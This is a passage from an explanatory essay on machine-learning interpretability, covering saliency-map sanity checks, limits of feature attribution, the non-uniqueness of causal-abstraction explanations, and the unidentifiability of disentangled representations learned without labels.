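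Interpretable models are harder to build for images and sound, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on such data. She proposes building some interpretability into the network, for instance by having it compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, and reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. Much of this evidence comes from her own projects, but she complains that journals prefer papers in which one algorithm clearly beats the others, which would exaggerate the advantage of complex models.

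Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, applies the question to medicine. He separates a strong version of Rudin's proposal, in which hospitals use regressions or decision trees, from a moderate one, in which they use deep networks with some interpretable parts. He doubts that the strong version can compete on medical images. As an example of the moderate version, he gives a mammogram network that Alina Barnett, Rudin and others built in 2021, which compares suspicious areas with typical examples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, radiologists scored 0.91 and the network scored about 0.07 lower. Grote notes that it is unclear how well an unconstrained network would have done, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making the network interpretable.

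Grote still leans towards interpretable models because he prefers stable performance across hospitals to excellent performance that can collapse. He admits that this is partly a value judgement, and that new kinds of network could disprove the claim that interpretable models are almost as accurate as opaque ones.

He also wonders whether it matters if developers build a map of important regions into a network's last layers or add it afterwards. The difference matters if the prediction depends on the map. In Rudin's photograph network, the similarities to the training images determine the label, whereas deleting a saliency map does not change the prediction. How the network computes those similarities may still be unclear.

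### Maps that ignore the model

Rudin's argument does not establish how wrong post-hoc explanations are in practice. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests for maps that mark the important pixels in an image. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map after each step. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that depends on what a network has learned should change in both tests.

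Plain gradient maps, which show how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the score, changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that drops negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, produced almost the same map even after the researchers had randomised every weight. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model. A radiologist might find such a map of a tumour convincing because it highlights the tumour's edges, where she would look anyway.

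Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. After several rounds of randomisation, the pattern of positive and negative values in its map had gone, but people could still make out the bird because the multiplication had copied it from the image.

Later researchers qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks to identify one object in images that contained several, such as a digit and a shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, so its earlier failure depended partly on the images. Researchers still use the original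 check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier and reports that they change when the weights do.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, not that it explains the label. Rudin prints two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

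### The right total, the wrong direction

Other post-hoc methods give each input a number, its attribution. Two of the most popular are SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of features, and Integrated Gradients. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such numbers can be useless for predicting how a model responds to a change. Their main theorem has four conditions:

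- The method is *complete*. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data or a blank image.
- The method is *linear*. If the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.
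- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's score rises or falls with income near a certain applicant. Any rule for inferring this from the attribution has one worst-case success rate for models whose score rises and another for models whose score falls. According to the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin.

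Three invented lending models show how this happens. Each uses only income, measured in units of $10,000. The applicant's income is 5 and the baseline is 0. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the score at 5 minus the score at 0.

| Score | At income 0 | At income 5 | Attribution | At income 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 × income − income² | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
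| 5 × income − income² | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

The top two models give income the same attribution, but a raise would increase the applicant's score in one and lower it in the other. In the last model, income has an attribution of zero, although a raise would lower her score by six points. The arithmetic is correct, but the attribution compares the applicant with the baseline, while she wants to compare herself with a richer version of herself.

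Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers made this mistake, taking attributions near zero to mean that a criterion for admitting patients had no effect on the results.

A worst-case theorem might not matter for the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to random guessing. The image result is less damaging than it seems, because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature and few people need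 to know what a single pixel does.

They recommend running the model on many altered inputs to test directly whether a small change in some features matters. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect an effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided that the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

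### Which falsehoods are harmless?

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that post-hoc explanations can work like idealisations in science, which misrepresent a thing but still help people understand it. For example, physicists explain why a heated gas in a closed container presses harder on the walls by treating its molecules as points that do not attract each other, although real molecules have a size and do attract each other. The philosopher Emily Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone does not disqualify an explanation, but wants researchers to check whether a particular distortion helps or deceives. In a 2024 paper, she concluded that the leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods still fell short.

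This is a good reply to Rudin's claim that an explanation is unacceptable because it must be wrong somewhere. But physicists know roughly when the simple theory of gases becomes inaccurate, for example at very high pressure. They also know that in ordinary conditions a more accurate theory would give nearly the same answer. Users of a post-hoc explanation often don't know when it is inaccurate, or whether it closely matches the model the rest of the time.

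The comparison suggests that a falsehood is harmless if correcting it would not change the answer to the user's question. The statement "the network computes income minus debt" is false of the network with units A and B, but it is harmless to an applicant deciding whether to pay off a loan, because the formula matches the network's output for every applicant. It would mislead an engineer who wanted to edit one of the units. ProPublica's linear model can likewise help describe how COMPAS scores differ between racial groups, but it cannot establish that COMPAS uses race. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

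The harm also depends on what the user does with the explanation. Grote describes networks that seemed to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays but relied on text in the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Even a crude saliency map may lead a developer to notice the text, which she can then cover to see whether the prediction changes. If the map was wrong, she has lost only a little time. A clinician who treats a highlighted patch as evidence of disease may have no such check, and Grote points out that the map doesn't show her what to look for in that patch.

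An explanation does not have to describe the model's own computation if the question is only about outputs and someone has checked the explanation over the relevant range of inputs. It does have to if the question is about the model's inner workings. Describing the computation is also much safer when the model will receive inputs unlike any that people have tested. Rudin's advice to use interpretable models remains sound for many tabular problems, though for a slightly different reason than the one she gives. If a short list of rules is as accurate as a more complex model, people can use the rules and do not have to work out which errors in an explanation are harmless.

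### Can agreement replace the truth?

Checking an explanation of a model's inner workings is difficult because researchers usually don't know the correct one. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose testing for consistency instead. They call a method robust if it gives similar explanations for similar models or cases, and different explanations for different ones. They call an explanation robust if several robust methods with the same goal produce it, and if those methods don't also agree where they should differ.

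Several known failures fit this scheme. Guided Backpropagation produced the same map for a trained network and a random one, and in Rudin's example, an image of a dog received the same map for two very different labels. Schuster and Boge also cite work in which LIME and SHAP rarely agreed. They say their criteria are necessary but not sufficient for trust, and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how often explanations that meet the criteria are correct.

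Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence when the methods share a flaw. For example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients would both give income an attribution of 5 in the top two lending models above. Comparing the models would expose the flaw, but a lender normally has only one.

Another difficulty with requiring similar explanations for similar models is deciding which models count as similar. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing the models' outputs and sometimes their architecture. The lending network with units A and B has the same outputs and architecture as the one whose units C and D compute the surplus and the shortfall, so the two count as similar. A method that correctly described the units of both networks would explain them differently and fail the test, while one that reported "income minus debt" for both would pass.

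## Can several conflicting explanations of one network pass the same tests?

Researchers can also test an explanation of a network's inner workings by changing some of the network's internal values and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) made this precise with a theory of when a simple causal model can stand in for a complicated one. The resulting test is among the strictest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms trained networks run. Even so, an explanation that passes it may not be the correct one.

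### Swapping values between two inputs

The researcher first proposes a simple algorithm with a few intermediate variables, and a mapping that assigns each variable to a part of the network. She then picks two inputs, a base and a source. She runs the network on the base, but overwrites the part that supposedly holds one of the variables with the activations it has for the source. This swap is an *interchange intervention*. She makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the outputs. If they match for every pair of inputs and every variable, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network under that mapping. In practice some swaps usually fail, so researchers report the *interchange-intervention accuracy*:

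accuracy = swaps after which the outputs match / all swaps

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this figure to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example that one can check by hand. A network has to answer "true" if its inputs x and y are both 1, and "false" otherwise. It has two units:

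P = 0.45x + 0.05y

Q = 0.05x + 0.5y

The answer is "true" if P + Q is greater than 1. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 1.05, and for other inputs it is at most 0.55, so the network never makes a mistake.

The proposed algorithm stores x in one variable and y in another, and answers "true" if both are 1. The mapping assigns x to P and y to Q. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). After the researcher swaps x, the algorithm has two 1s and answers "true". The network now has P = 0.45 from the source and Q = 0.5 from the base, which add up to 0.95, so it answers "false". These are all the combinations for which the algorithm answers "true":

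| P comes from | Q comes from | P + Q | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.05 | true | true |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | false | true |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.00 | false | true |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.95 | false | true |

There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 swaps. Three fail for each variable, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. These swaps fail because each unit also responds slightly to the other input, and the network needs both small contributions to get above 1.

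Geiger and colleagues wanted networks that follow a chosen algorithm, so they trained this one to give the algorithm's answer after a failed swap. One update of the weights raised the accuracy to 100%. They also point out that no ordinary input produces the state P = 0.45 and Q = 0.5. A swap can therefore test a network under conditions that never occur in ordinary use, so its results may mislead, as the effects of brain damage can.

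In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the activations before the swap, so that a variable can correspond to a direction instead of a unit. It trains the rotation to make as many swaps as possible match.

Geiger and colleagues write that this kind of analysis determines how a network actually achieves its behaviour, rather than how it could. That would follow if only one algorithm could pass the tests.

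### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

At least two algorithms fit the lending network from earlier. Its units compute A = 2 × income + debt and B = income + debt, and its score is 2A − 3B. In one explanation, the network computes the income (A − B) and the debt (2B − A), then subtracts the debt from the income. In another, it computes the total of income and debt (B) and the debt (2B − A), then subtracts the debt twice from the total.

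In one example, the base is an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, and the source is an applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 1. To swap the income in the first account, a researcher sets A to 15 and B to 9. The score becomes 3, matching the predicted 6 − 3. To swap the total in the other account, the researcher sets A to 11 and B to 7. The score becomes 1, matching the predicted 7 − 3 − 3. Both accounts also pass every other possible swap.

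Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that passed the tests in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched in two ways, both following common practice.

In one search, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the task alone. They tested every possible set of units and connections by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

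In the other search, Méloux and colleagues started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and tried to map each onto the network. XOR can be computed in several ways, for instance as "x or y, but not both" or as "x without y, or y without x". Both algorithms passed with 100% accuracy. Together they had 159 perfect mappings, even after the researchers discarded any that a broader mapping already covered.

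Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection, and the same algorithm in two places counts as two conflicting explanations. A researcher would probably regard many of the 45,543 as versions of the same explanation. But at least two different algorithms get perfect scores on the XOR network, which is enough to show that the test doesn't identify a unique explanation.

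It is less clear how much this matters for useful models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not clearly fall further with more gates. A network that has to compute more may have fewer spare components that could do the same job. But the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may be different, but want anyone who believes this to show why the problem would disappear.

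### When the mapping does the work

The mappings in these examples were fairly simple, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows complex ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may choose any reversible mapping, every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences and digital images are. No layer may lose information about the input. For each possible output, every layer must have some pattern of activations that leads to it. The network must also have enough units, in the right order, to give every variable of the algorithm a place and leave at least one unit per layer unused.

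The proof works because every layer still encodes the whole input. A complicated enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and then choose activations that make the later layers produce that output. The algorithm therefore passes the test because the mapping does the computation.

Most of the theorem's assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the networks behind current language models) with random weights almost certainly keep all information about the input. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, and finding one from a limited number of examples could be impossible.

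Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to find such mappings for Pythia, a family of small language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here Juana. The algorithm picks the name using a single variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They used a second neural network that can run in reverse as the mapping, and trained it on a million swaps.

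The algorithm scored 100% on models with random weights, at all four sizes tested. These models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves it. With a linear mapping, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the score came close to 100% only after full training.

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the test sentences, though new, contained names that also occurred in the sentences used to train the mapping. When the researchers used separate sets of names, they could no longer find a mapping that worked for the untrained model, so the earlier mapping had apparently learned something about particular names. For the fully trained model, the complex mapping still scored 100% and the linear one did fairly well.

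### Choosing between the explanations that pass

One remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. They trained networks to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)" using one of two known algorithms. The first works out "a and b" and "b and c", then joins them with "or". The second works out "a or c", then joins it to b with "and". With a linear mapping, the first algorithm scored perfectly in the network trained to use it, while the second scored about 75%. In the network trained to use the second, the first scored about 65% with a linear mapping. With a complex mapping, both algorithms scored almost 100% in both networks.

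The linear mapping picked the right algorithm each time, but the training had put each variable into a fixed group of units, where a linear mapping can easily find it. Ordinary training does not do this, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information in other ways. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as points on a circle.

Linear mappings don't guarantee a single explanation either, because both accounts of the lending network use only sums and differences of A and B. If researchers allow only rotations, both accounts fail, because the directions for income and debt are not at right angles, and neither are those for the total and the debt. A third account, in which the network computes income minus debt in a single step, then passes. Which explanation passes depends on which mappings the researcher allows, and that choice rests on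 a belief about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues point out that it is hard to test such a belief with a method that already assumes it.

Others would prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that this rule still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for needing one more unit than its rival. The simplicity of the mapping may be a better guide than the simplicity of the algorithm. For the largest Pythia model, Sutter and colleagues got near-perfect scores with an eight-layer mapping at every stage of training, but mappings of one or two layers succeeded only later. So the complexity a mapping needs seems to reflect what the model has learned. But nobody knows how to weigh complexity against accuracy, for example, whether a perfect score with a two-layer mapping is better evidence than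 95% with a linear one. Researchers debated the same question about probes without settling it.

A more convincing requirement is that the mapping work on new inputs. The mapping for the untrained model failed on the separate names, and that test required no assumption about how models store information. But the inputs have to be new in a way that matters. In the experiment with a, b and c, the test inputs were new random numbers, and the wrong algorithm still passed with a complex mapping. Testing on new inputs is a good way to catch a mapping that has memorised its examples, but several algorithms may still pass.

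### Do the explanations really conflict?

Researchers might also accept that a network has several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can write in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form. The two forms posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. Researchers who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

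In the lending network, this is harmless when each account is used to predict the effect of its own changes to A and B, because both predict correctly. The accounts conflict if someone claims that one of them is *the* algorithm, or asks a question without saying what is held fixed. Suppose an engineer asks how the score changes if the network's value for debt rises by one. In the account with income and debt, the score falls by one because income stays the same. In the account with total and debt, it falls by two because the total stays the same, so income must fall by one. Both answers are correct, so the engineer has to specify whether income or the total is held fixed.

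The mistake can be more serious with circuits. Each of the 85 XOR circuits is sufficient for the task when the rest of the network is removed, but that does not make any of them necessary. Someone who disables one circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour may find that another circuit produces it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should match their claims to their evidence. One of its examples is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusals from the activations at some layer, the researcher has found a correlation. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, she has found a cause, at least for the prompts she tried. She can't yet call it *the* refusal mechanism, or assume that it will work against new ways to get round refusals. A claim about what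 the model would have done with one particular prompt needs further assumptions about what stays fixed.

Joshi and colleagues applied this scheme to 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how readers interpret words such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between claims and evidence more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

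Not every task needs a unique explanation. Tests can narrow the candidates to a set that those tests cannot distinguish, and how small the set must be depends on the task. Recovering the variables in any linear mixture is enough to sort inputs into two classes. Steering a model's behaviour may require only the right group of directions, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual variables.

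This is a better position than insisting on one true algorithm or judging explanations by success alone. In 2025, Neel Nanda and others proposed judging explanations solely by their success on practical tasks that stand in for researchers' ultimate goals. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task is informative only if explanations that would fail at the real goal would also fail at the task. This objection seems right for a model that people will try to misuse.

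Researchers can narrow the group by adding assumptions or collecting more varied data. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns from pairs of texts in which some concepts differ, and provably recovers the concepts that vary, though not their order or scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot separate them. A similar limit applies to learning disentangled representations.

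## What is a disentangled representation, and can one be learned without labels?

A researcher can train a model whose variables have clear meanings from the start, instead of searching for the variables of a finished network. In 2013 Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent proposed that a good representation should disentangle the factors behind the data, such as an object's shape, position and lighting. In *β-VAE* (2017), Higgins, Matthey and colleagues take this to mean that a single latent dimension responds to changes in a single generative factor and hardly at all to changes in the others.

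In a model of fruit, for example, one latent dimension (or latent) might track shape, another colour and another size. A simple classifier could then recognise apples from the shape latent alone, and would work as well for small green apples as for big red ones. The classifier would also be decomposable in Lipton's sense.

### Two definitions

The informal idea leaves open what counts as a factor, and whether one factor may take up several latents. The most common formal definition allows only one latent per factor. If the images in a dataset differ only in size and brightness, a code with two latents is disentangled if it equals

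( f(size), g(brightness) )

or the same two entries in the other order, where f and g are any reversible functions. The size latent may run backwards or on a logarithmic scale, but it must not change when only the brightness does.

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) start from changes instead of factors. They imagine a single object on a grid. It can move horizontally or vertically, reappearing at the opposite edge if it moves off the grid, and it can change colour by stepping around a circle of hues. Each of these changes affects only one property. Physicists call such changes symmetries. They form a group, which means that any two changes in a row amount to another change in the group, and that every change has an opposite that undoes it. This group splits into three subgroups, one for horizontal moves, one for vertical moves and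 one for colour.

A disentangled code has to meet two conditions. Encoding the object after a change must give the same result as making a matching change to the object's code:

code(change(object)) = matching change(code(object))

The code must also split into separate parts, each of which responds to only one subgroup. Changing the colour then changes the colour part of the code but neither of the position parts. Higgins and colleagues call the representation linearly disentangled if the changes to the code are also linear, meaning that each can be made by multiplying by a matrix.

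A representation can meet one definition but not the other. Suppose there are twelve hues, 30° apart on the circle, and the code stores each hue as the point (cos θ, sin θ). A step to the next hue rotates this point by 30°, which is a linear transformation. The code is therefore disentangled in the symmetry sense, but it doesn't meet the other definition because it uses two latents for one factor.

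The symmetry definition also implies that some properties cannot be separated. Turning a book 90° about one axis and then 90° about another leaves it facing a different way than making the same turns in the opposite order. The group of rotations in three dimensions therefore does not split into one subgroup per axis, and a representation has to keep rotations about all three axes in one part.

A harder problem is that some groups split in more than one way. Suppose the grid has twelve columns and there are twelve hues. One could replace "one step right" with "one step right and one hue onwards". This combined change and the ordinary hue change together still produce every combination of column and hue. The code that fits this second division stores the column and the difference between hue and column. It meets both conditions as fully as the code for column and hue, though it seems unnatural.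 Higgins and colleagues accept that a group can split into subgroups that mix colour and position. They assume that the world has a natural decomposition, leave the search for it to later work, and suggest that an agent could find it by acting on things and observing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that such interaction is necessary.

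### The β-VAE

In practice, most researchers who wanted disentangled codes modified the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that they train together. An encoder turns an image x into a code z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. The encoder does not output one fixed code. For each latent it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. The β-VAE of 2017 is trained to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over all images:

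E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image. In this term, p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image x given the code z, and E is the average over random draws of z.

The second term is a charge for information. It measures the distance between q(z|x), the encoder's distribution for this image, and p(z), a fixed distribution in which every latent is an independent standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1. For a single latent the distance is

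½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If the encoder gives μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the latent adds no penalty to the loss, but it also gives the decoder no information about the image. A latent with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds a penalty of about 3.8 at β = 1, where the model is an ordinary VAE. The multiplier β scales this penalty, so at β = 4 the same latent adds about 15.2 and lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that. A higher β therefore makes reconstructions worse, and fine detail is usually lost first.

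Higgins and colleagues expected a high β to encourage separation as well. The fixed distribution p(z) has independent latents, and they assumed that at least some of the factors behind the data are independent too. They reasoned that when a high β limits how much information the latents carry, the most efficient code should give each of these factors its own latent. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) likewise attributes the effect to the limit on information passing from encoder to decoder. The argument is plausible but incomplete because, as Higgins and colleagues pointed out, many codes with independent latents are not disentangled.

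The β-VAE's pictures were impressive for the time. On a dataset of celebrity faces, with β = 250, one latent turned the head, another changed the expression and another changed the hairstyle. In an ordinary VAE, the latent that turned the head also changed expression, glasses and gender. For a dataset of chairs, a β of 5 was enough. The researchers couldn't reliably choose β from the value of the objective, so they had to choose it by eye or with a score that uses some labels.

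Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, worked out what the second term charges for. Averaged over all images, it is the sum of three quantities:

| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mutual information between image and code | How much the code reveals about which image it came from |
| Total correlation | How far the latents are from being independent of one another, over the whole dataset |
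| Distance of each latent from the standard normal | Whether each latent, taken alone, has the intended spread |

A β-VAE multiplies all three terms by β, which increases the penalty on mutual information even though a code is useful only if it contains information about the image. The β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by β. Hyunjik Kim and Andriy Mnih independently arrived at an equivalent objective in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), and argue that increasing the penalty on mutual information is neither necessary nor desirable. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, raising β eventually made the β-VAE's latents less useful, while the β-TCVAE's codes became more disentangled and the model still fitted the data better.

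### Two scores

Such comparisons need a number. Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, the researcher works out how much information every latent carries about it, and takes the difference between the best latent and the second best:

gap = (information in the best latent − information in the second best) / entropy of the factor

The entropy is the total uncertainty about the factor, so the gap lies between 0 and 1. MIG is the average gap over all factors.

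The DCI disentanglement score, which Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced in 2018, starts from the latents instead. The researcher trains a model to predict each factor from the code and records how important each latent was for each prediction. For a single latent, she scales the importances so that they add up to 1, computes their entropy and subtracts it from 1. If a latent has an importance of 0.9 for size and 0.1 for brightness, the score is

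1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531

Importances of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 1, so the score is 0. With more than two factors, the base of the logarithm is the number of factors. The score for the whole code is the average of the latents' scores, weighted by their importance.

DCI rewards latents that serve only one factor, and MIG rewards factors that depend on only one latent. Four invented codes show the difference:

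| Code | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| Size in one latent, brightness in another | 1 | 1 |
| Size and brightness mixed equally in two latents | 0 | 0 |
| Size in one latent, hue as a point on a circle in two others | 1 | 0.5 |
| Size and brightness, each from 0 to 9, packed into one latent as 10 × size + brightness | 0 | 1 |

In the code with the circle, cos θ and sin θ carry equal information about the hue, so the gap for hue is 0 and the average with size is 0.5. The packed latent gets a perfect MIG because no other latent carries any information, although it is completely entangled. Trained models don't seem to reach these extremes, since a large comparison found that DCI and MIG usually rank them similarly. Both scores require a dataset whose true factors the researcher already knows, and as functionally grounded measures they don't measure whether anyone understands the model.

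### Why unlabelled images cannot settle the matter

Suppose that every image in a dataset shows one object, and that its size s and brightness b, measured as deviations from the average, are independent standard normal variables. A decoder draws the image from s and b. Now define two new variables:

u = (s + b) / √2

v = (s − b) / √2

The probability density of two independent standard normal variables depends only on the sum of their squares, and this sum stays the same:

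u² + v² = (s² + 2sb + b² + s² − 2sb + b²) / 2 = s² + b²

Going from (s, b) to (u, v) turns and flips the plane without stretching it, so u and v are also independent standard normal variables. A second decoder can recover s = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, then draw the same image as before. Both models therefore produce the same images with the same probabilities, so no number of unlabelled images would be enough to tell them apart.

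But the second code is thoroughly entangled. If an object with a brightness of 1 grows from size 1 to size 2, u rises from 1.41 to 2.12 and v from 0 to 0.71. Increasing u alone makes the object both larger and brighter. Because b and −b are equally likely, u and v carry the same amount of information about size, and likewise about brightness, so MIG is 0. The total correlation is also 0, since u and v are independent, so penalizing total correlation would not rule out this code.

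*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the problem is not limited to normally distributed factors. For any two or more independent factors z that have a probability density, there are infinitely many reversible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, while every entry of f(z) changes with every factor almost everywhere. The proof reduces the general case to the rotation by replacing each factor's value with its percentile, converting the percentile into a standard normal value, rotating these values so that they all mix, and reversing the first two steps. The images alone therefore cannot determine whether a method should disentangle z or f(z), and a code that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other.

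Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that unlabelled data do not determine the sources behind a nonlinear mixture. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), by Francesco Locatello, explains that the newer theorem also shows that alternative sources that fit the same data can be completely entangled, and that it covers images that depend partly on chance.

The theorem concerns arbitrary datasets. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that it does not account for any structure that real data may have. A method can therefore succeed without labels, but only if it has a built-in preference for certain codes, called an inductive bias, and that preference suits the data.

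### Twelve thousand models

The VAEs of the time might have had the right bias by luck. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE, including the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE, on seven datasets of simple images, such as flat shapes, cars and toys. They used six strengths of regularisation (set by β in a β-VAE) and 50 random seeds for each combination, training 12,600 models in total. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

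On average, the kind of VAE explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. The kind of VAE and the strength of regularisation together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a model with a bad setting and a lucky seed scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Luck would matter less if a developer could train fifty models and keep the best. But she needs labels to compute the scores, and a developer with enough labels could use them in training. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the total correlation, had no clear relation to the scores. Locatello and colleagues also tried reusing settings. They picked the setting that scored highest on one dataset, trained with it again and compared the result with a randomly chosen model:

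| Where the researchers reused the setting | How often it did at least as well as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same dataset and score, new seed | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% |
| Different dataset and score | 54.9% |

A developer with a new, unlabelled dataset faces the situation in the last two rows, where the reused setting does little better than chance.

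The methods penalise the randomly drawn codes, whereas researchers usually take the encoder's means as the representation. The study also found that stronger regularisation generally made the drawn codes less correlated but, for most methods, made the means more correlated.

The six strengths were fixed in advance, so some methods might have done better with others, but the basic finding has lasted. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) trained the same kinds of model with ten seeds each. On 3DShapes, a dataset of coloured objects in a simple room, the average DCI was 0.53 ± 0.30 for the β-VAE and 0.65 ± 0.30 for the β-TCVAE. On dSprites, a dataset of flat white shapes, the averages were only 0.19 and 0.30.

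### What has to be added

The simplest addition is a few labels, but weaker hints can be enough. Suppose the learner receives pairs of images that differ in only one factor, with no label for which factor it is. If the object grows from size 1 to size 2, only one entry of the code (s, b) changes, while both entries of (u, v) do. A method that looks for codes in which one entry changes per pair can therefore reject (u, v). *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) used a related task, in which a model received two images and an instruction, such as "take the shape from the second image", and had to produce the combined image. The models it describes in detail typically scored above 0.95 on a measure of how well latents match factors.

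Time, or any other variable recorded with the data, can also help. As *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) recounts, Hyvärinen and colleagues proved in 2019 that such a variable can make the sources of a nonlinear mixture identifiable. The sources must be independent once its value is known, and it must influence them strongly enough. Suppose that brightness has a variance of 4 by day and ¼ by night, while size always has a variance of 1. The covariance of u and v is

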